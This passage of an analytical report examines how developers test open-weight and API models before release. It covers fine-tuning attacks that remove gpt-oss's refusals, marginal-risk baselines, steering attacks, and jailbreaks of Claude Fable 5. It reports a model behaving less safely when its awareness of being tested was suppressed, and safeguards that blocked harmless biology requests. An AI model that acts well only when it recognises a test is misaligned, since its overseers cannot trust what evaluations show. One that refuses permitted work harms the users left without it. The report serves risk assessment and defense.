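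The most heavily trained copy did not do best on every test. On 101 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, gpt-oss scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed and 36.4% after the full training. The difference of about six questions may be chance, but a developer looking for the worst case should still test every version and report the highest score.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge by filtering hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, the researchers removed refusal from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology, apparently because a model can learn nearly as much from half the text on a subject as from all of it. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted long fine-tuning, had removed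 nearly all the text their filter flagged.

### What the hacking training added

The hacking copy trained on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was 3 points below o3's. Without hints, none of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks.

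The training could do little to improve performance because the original model never refused these tasks, and web pages helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Repeated attempts were another way to raise the score. The earlier formula for *K* independent tries doesn't fit well here, because a model that fails a puzzle tends to fail it again in the same way. Wallace and colleagues instead fitted

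share solved within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the success rate of one try and α measures how much the tries differ. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If α were 0.5, 100 tries would be worth only 10 independent ones. By this estimate the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws in private could afford that many, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

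### The two questions that decided the release

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of the two questions behind the release decision was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, a level defined in the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

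Part of the argument was that o3 had scored higher and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But according to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, o3 was close to the threshold and had already passed the expert score on three of four biology tests. The judgment therefore depended heavily on the fourth, the test on published procedures. OpenAI added the test on unpublished procedures during the review, and o3 scored below the experts on that one too.

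METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check the scores they see against those thresholds. METR's review was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight.

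The second question was whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close even to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The existing models had neither the special training nor the web search that gpt-oss had. With both, they would probably have scored higher, which would have made gpt-oss look less exceptional and the whole group look more dangerous.

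OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI used their results to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. These models from other companies made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

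The second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models with those already available, but says most evaluations of open models still don't do this systematically.

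*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the paper finds the baseline unclear. It could be the world without AI, the world with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the developer's own earlier models. If developers also count the models they expect competitors to release, each can use the others' expected recklessness to excuse its own.

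Closed models make it harder to choose a baseline for measuring what a new open model adds. In the earlier example, an output filter cut the share of requests on which an attacker received a harmful answer from 90% to 4.5%. A new open model that answers 80% seems to add nothing when compared with the closed model without its filter, but it gives the attacker about 75 more answers per 100 requests than the filtered model does. Using a version of o3 without refusals as the baseline has this drawback. However, an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking parts may get more from a closed model than the filter's success rate suggests.

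Small increases in capability can also add up to a serious risk. Suppose developers publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model, and experts think that a score of 80 would make serious harm likely. If the best open model scores 62 and each new release adds 4 points, the fifth release reaches 82, even though every release passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's first question covers absolute risk, but a fixed limit is a reliable check only if the developer can't change it without disclosing the change. This is why METR's request for published thresholds matters.

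*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that risk management in established fields aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Showing that a model is no worse than its rivals doesn't show that the rivals are acceptable.

### How long a result lasts

In a worst-case test, one team searches for attacks using the methods available at the time, so the result, like that of any other attack, is a lower bound on the true worst case. As methods improve, later attackers can use them on the same published weights. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that might have raised their scores, including larger and more varied training sets, more elaborate software around the model, and further training on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. A later attacker can try all of these, perhaps using a stronger model to write the training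 examples.

The attacker may also have more money than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the new weights for anyone to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to test again after any material change in training data, training methods, tools or the form of release. Once a model's weights are public, developers can use a worrying new result only to warn others and inform their decision about the next model.

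### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline has risen quickly since gpt-oss. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding an earlier closed model with results similar to the open-weight model's and comparing their release dates.

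On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models lagged further behind in a simulated company network attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell short of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

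The estimate covers only hacking, though AISI elsewhere cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances in hacking. The estimate may slightly overstate the gap, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

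A model that trails the best closed model by five months can still add a lot of risk, because it may be the first with that level of ability that anyone can run without monitoring. It may also be cheaper, which test scores alone don't measure. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same kind of comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. During the gap, defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

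### Releases judged by their refusals

OpenAI's study was unusual because it was both thorough and public. Che and colleagues noted that Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 without publishing tampering tests. Wallace and colleagues write that developers of recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refuses. A developer may run stricter tests privately, but outsiders can't check them.

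Outside testers have since examined several newer open models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts. Because these models refuse so rarely, an ordinary test comes close to showing what they can do without safeguards, but it doesn't show what they could do after training aimed at hacking or biology, which was the second half of OpenAI's method.

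That second half matters most when a developer says it has weakened a dangerous ability, as Moonshot said of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. A short fine-tuning attack like those in Che and colleagues' experiments would help show whether Moonshot's change is likely to last once the weights are public.

### Closed models without their safeguards

Developers also test versions of closed models that don't refuse requests. OpenAI says it made such a version of ChatGPT Agent with the same kind of training it used on gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues did the same with o4-mini. Outside testers can get a similar result by having the provider switch off its filters, as AISI and its US counterpart did when they compared American models with Kimi K3.

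The threat questions show why this is necessary. With its safeguards intact, gpt-oss scored 0.0%, which would suggest that it could give no help. The 62.5% it scored without refusals is a better guide to its knowledge. But neither score shows how hard the safeguards are to bypass, since a model could get the same two scores whether its safeguards failed at the first jailbreak or withstood months of attack.

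*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and a copy with them removed. They found that the gap grew with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, across models with half a billion to 405 billion weights. Larger models know more, so the gap can grow even if safeguards are equally easy to remove at every size.

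The danger of an API-served model depends on what the model can do and how often attackers get past its safeguards. Suppose two closed models each answer 70 of 100 dangerous questions when their refusals and filters are off. The first model's safeguards let through 1% of these answers and the second's let through half, so an attacker gets about one answer from the first and 35 from the second. A test without safeguards gives both models the same score. A provider can use that score to judge how much protection a model needs, but measuring how well the safeguards work requires attacks on the complete product.

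An attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so potential harm is a much closer guide to actual harm. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals its weights, but testing a version without refusals may not be severe enough in that case. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further in biology but only removed the refusals from o3. A thief with o3's weights and the budget the study assumed could also have trained it further, and might have raised its scores above those in the table.

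## Which threat model should govern release

The same model can look dangerous in a test of its weights and safe in a test of the complete product, so a developer has to choose which result to base the release decision on. Che and colleagues disagree with Mishra and colleagues about what internal-state tests mean for models served through an API. When OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, it assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. Gomes, however, argues that restricting open weights does not address the main problem.

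### Testing beyond expected stress

Che and colleagues want internal-state tests to inform every release, even when users will reach the model only through an API. They argue that testers can't try every prompt, that internal-state attacks usually work at least as well as known prompt attacks, and that engineers rightly test structures beyond the expected load. If a model withstands internal changes, its developer can be more confident that it will withstand untried prompts.

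Nearly all current models fail tests of resistance to internal-state attacks. A provider that required a pass would release almost nothing, and would hold back even products whose filters and monitoring make misuse rare. A test that nearly every model fails is also little help in choosing between models. Steering, for example, gave nearly the same result on the ordinary Llama 3 8B as on a version that was much harder to attack with text.

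Too much caution makes an API less useful to its users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to block too much rather than too little. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards passed requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such mistakes. The company still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology, which are useful for both medicine and weapons.

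Anthropic later decided it could do without roughly six of every seven biology blocks. Internal-state tests did not cause these blocks, but a provider that planned for attackers with full access to a model's internals would have reason to block even more.

Che and colleagues' position still holds despite this objection if the test is only one factor in the release decision. Suppose a few steps of fine-tuning undo a model's refusals. The provider then knows that it must rely mostly on its filters, monitoring and protection against theft, and can test those harder before launch. But a provider that doesn't decide beforehand how a bad result would change its plans can run the test and release the model as planned.

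### Matching the test to the attacker's access

Mishra and colleagues want evaluators to separate results that depend on internal access from results that depend on prompts. They reason that API users control only text, and that steering puts a model in a state that almost surely no prompt reproduces. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, bypassing the person's own control. They conclude that success with steering doesn't automatically imply a risk from API users, but accept that steering is a real threat when someone has the weights.

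But a prompt can produce the same harmful answer through a different internal state, so a successful steering attack can still be a warning, as some internal-state attacks were in the biology experiment. If evaluators report the two results separately, a provider may also find it easier to dismiss the alarming one as irrelevant to its product.

Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but behaved unsafely more often when steering suppressed its awareness that it was being tested. One steering vector led to a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. Customers could not apply that vector through an API, but the result still matters for an API release because the model may have done well on the ordinary tests partly by recognizing them. Steering may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% is not an estimate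 of how often it misbehaves with customers.

An evaluator can report such results separately without discarding them, by publishing both success rates and stating the access each attack needs, so that nobody mistakes a high success rate under steering for a customer's chance of success. Che and colleagues could accept that. Their disagreement with Mishra and colleagues is over a model whose internal-state results are alarming but whose complete product has withstood every prompt attack tried. Che and colleagues' argument supports searching longer for successful prompts before release, while Mishra and colleagues' argument gives no reason to wait.

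### Assuming that safeguards will fail

Attackers can remove refusals cheaply and nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning and on how much risk the release would add.

Assuming that every attacker can retrain a model overstates the skill of most people who might misuse one, and refusals might still stop them. But an unskilled attacker can download a copy that someone else has altered, so only one person has to do the technical work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

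Another objection is that developers have little reason to improve safeguards if the release decision gives no credit for them. But existing defenses deserve little credit. Developers often report that a defense withstood thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the best defenses added after training, those defenses withstood only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues conclude that such defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

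A safeguard can still count in a model's favor under OpenAI's method if it leaves the attacker with a less capable model. Filtering biology texts out of the training data had this effect in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. The same result would lower a model's scores in a worst-case test, while more frequent refusals alone would not.

As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

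### The costs of restricting open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, begins by noting that closed models, like open ones, are vulnerable to fine-tuning. He adds that much of the world depends on open weights because it can't train leading models itself. According to research he cites, only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the chips needed for advanced AI.

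Gomes's last premise is that people who lose legitimate access turn to channels that nobody monitors. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He concludes that governments should make openness safer instead of restricting it. He proposes chips that certify what they are running, limits on large uncertified jobs, and an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

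The first premise doesn't account for recall, and the evidence for displacement is indirect. Smugglers can buy restricted chips because manufacturers sell them to other customers, and employees can open a prohibited chatbot because it is online. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, theft is the only comparable source. Certified chips would not control models that already run on ordinary computers, and Gomes lists older hardware among the problems his proposal has to solve.

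His argument about costs doesn't depend on these points. Open weights let people adapt models without relying on a foreign provider, and Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Gomes also suggests that subsidized access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them. A release decision should count these benefits, but they don't justify a milder test of the possible harm.

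### A ten-day breach and a permanent release

A hypothetical example shows how the ability to recall a model combines with the number of attackers and the severity of harm. A developer can offer a new model through an API, which would bring the public $100 million in benefits over two years, or publish its weights, which would bring $150 million. After two years, other open models will match it, so the release will no longer add risk.

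The API's safeguard fails once, and the provider patches it after ten days. The open model has no effective safeguard for the whole two years, or 730 days. While the model is unprotected, *N* people a day try to use it to cause harm they could not cause otherwise. One in 1,000 succeeds, and each success causes *H* million dollars of damage. In millions of dollars, the expected harm is

API release: 10 × *N* × *H* / 1,000 = 0.01 × *N* × *H*

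Open release: 730 × *N* × *H* / 1,000 = 0.73 × *N* × *H*.

With 50 attackers a day and $10 million of damage per success, the API release causes $5 million of harm and the open release $365 million. Net of harm, the API release is worth $95 million and the open release loses $215 million. With only 5 attackers a day, the harm falls to $0.5 million for the API release and $36.5 million for the open release. The API release is then worth $99.5 million and the open release $113.5 million, so publishing the weights becomes the better choice.

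| Attackers per day | $100,000 of damage per success | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Open release | Open release | API release |
| 50 | Open release | API release | Neither |
| 500 | Open release | API release | Neither |

The best choice changes from an open release to an API release when *N* × *H* passes about 69, and from an API release to no release when it passes 10,000. With 50 attackers a day and $1 billion of harm per success, even a ten-day breach causes $500 million of expected harm. The provider would need a safeguard that is less likely to fail, because a patch can't undo damage already done.

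The example assumes that both releases attract the same number of attackers per day. But a jailbreak for a popular service needs no special hardware, and someone may post it where many people see it. If the jailbreak drew more than 73 times as many attackers per day as the open model, it would do more harm in ten days than the open model would in two years.

An argument from marginal risk also has to count marginal benefits. Suppose a comparable open model is due in 60 days instead of two years. In the case with 50 attackers and $10 million per success, the harm from publishing falls from $365 million to $30 million. The extra benefit also falls, from $50 million to about $4 million if it accrues evenly, because people could soon study and adapt the other model. Publishing would still cause $25 million more harm than the API release, so the API would still be the better choice. Comparing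 the reduced harm with the original $50 million benefit would make publishing seem better.

A recall can itself be very disruptive. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

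Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, which would make the marginal risk small. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't compare the two assessments.

Fable 5 returned after 18 days. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, its customers lost access over a small risk. The same power to switch off a model could prevent serious harm if a jailbreak were more dangerous.

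### What rules and company frameworks require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and gives providers of such models extra duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough to attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they release the model, so the Code covers both threat models. Signatories also have to state which thieves their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

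Gomes points out a gap in the European rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing power to qualify as significant. The person who removes them may therefore have no duty to test anything, which makes the original developer's tests before release especially important.

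In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk. The draft emphasizes marginal risk and treats the release of weights as a step that a developer can hardly reverse. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary program under which the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. AP reported on July 1 that the government had not yet fully developed the program. Unlike the guidance and the program, the order to suspend Fable 5 was binding. It was a response to a prompt attack on a released product.

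The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with High capability. For a model served through an API, the attackers are malicious users, and separate security controls address theft of the weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the same capability levels to a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers both misuse of a deployed model and theft of model weights. For each dangerous level of capability, it sets out how well the company should protect the weights and what safeguards the deployed model needs.

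Anthropic has said which prompt attackers it wants to withstand. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It expected that it might one day face more sophisticated attackers, including large state-sponsored teams. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, based on a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The goal concerns attackers who have only prompts. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard deals with people who try to steal the weights.

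A framework's strictness depends on its thresholds, which companies can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anthropic discloses such changes, so outsiders can ask whether a model passed because it was safer or because the threshold had changed.

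The two threat models also lay behind two delays at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in November that the danger of a cyberattack or biological weapon depends on a model's safeguards and how developers test them. He revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause depended on how well external safeguards resist misuse by the product's users.

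Amodei separately announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main aims were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

### Staged release

A developer can also widen access to a model in steps and stop if it finds a problem. Casper and colleagues recommend this for open-weight models, starting with a small group of testers or an API, which can include a fine-tuning service. They note that a developer who plans to publish the weights would usually not restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see how people will misuse the model. Attackers then have little reason to disguise their data.

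However, a trial that reveals no misuse is weak evidence of safety, because someone planning serious misuse can wait until the weights are released and then work unobserved. The trial is better at revealing uses that the developer hadn't thought of, including accidental damage to safeguards by honest customers.

Other intermediate forms of release keep part of the model under the developer's control. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's servers. Users can study part of the model, but they may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers if these are a small share of the model. With a language model, the user's computer also has to exchange data with the server for every token, which slows the model down. Another option is to lock the model to approved hardware, though Casper and colleagues doubt that many users would have the specialized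 chips. A third is to publish the model in encrypted form and let it compute on encrypted inputs. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

Developers of closed models usually stage access by customer. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. After the June suspension, the government let the defenders use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 was still restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). AP reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

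In the worked example, vetting customers lowers *N*, the number of attackers, without making any single attack harder, so its value depends on keeping unvetted people out. The contractors who obtained an unauthorized key to Mythos Preview got past this kind of protection without a jailbreak.

Staged release works best if the developer decides in advance what would stop the next step. For an open-weight model, the full worst-case test has to come before the last step.

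### Which test should decide

Release decisions should be based on a test that gives attackers the access they will have in practice. Supporting tests can give them more access or less, to reveal weaknesses that the main test may miss or to prepare for a change in access.

| Deployment | Governing test | Supporting test | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Dangerous ability after removing refusals and adding specialist training, in absolute terms and compared with existing models | Prompt attacks, to find out how little effort misuse takes | Ability close to a level that makes severe harm likely, or a defense that keeps this ability low after long fine-tuning by outside testers |
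| API with prompts only | Adaptive prompt attacks on the complete product, including filters and monitoring | Pruning and short fine-tuning of the weights, without filters | A universal jailbreak that the provider can't patch quickly, new prompts that confirm an internal warning, or poor protection against theft |
| API with fine-tuning | Fine-tuning attacks through the provider's own service, with its screening on | Unrestricted fine-tuning, and prompt attacks on the untuned model | Harmful tuned models that pass the screening, or closure of the service |
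| Limited access with fewer filters | Prompt attacks on the version these customers get, and attempts to gain access without approval | Ability without safeguards | Leaked credentials, or a plan to admit customers without vetting |
| API first, open weights later | The API test before the first stage and the open-weight test before publication | Misuse and accidental damage that the developer observes during the API stage | A worst-case result above the limit the developer set in advance |
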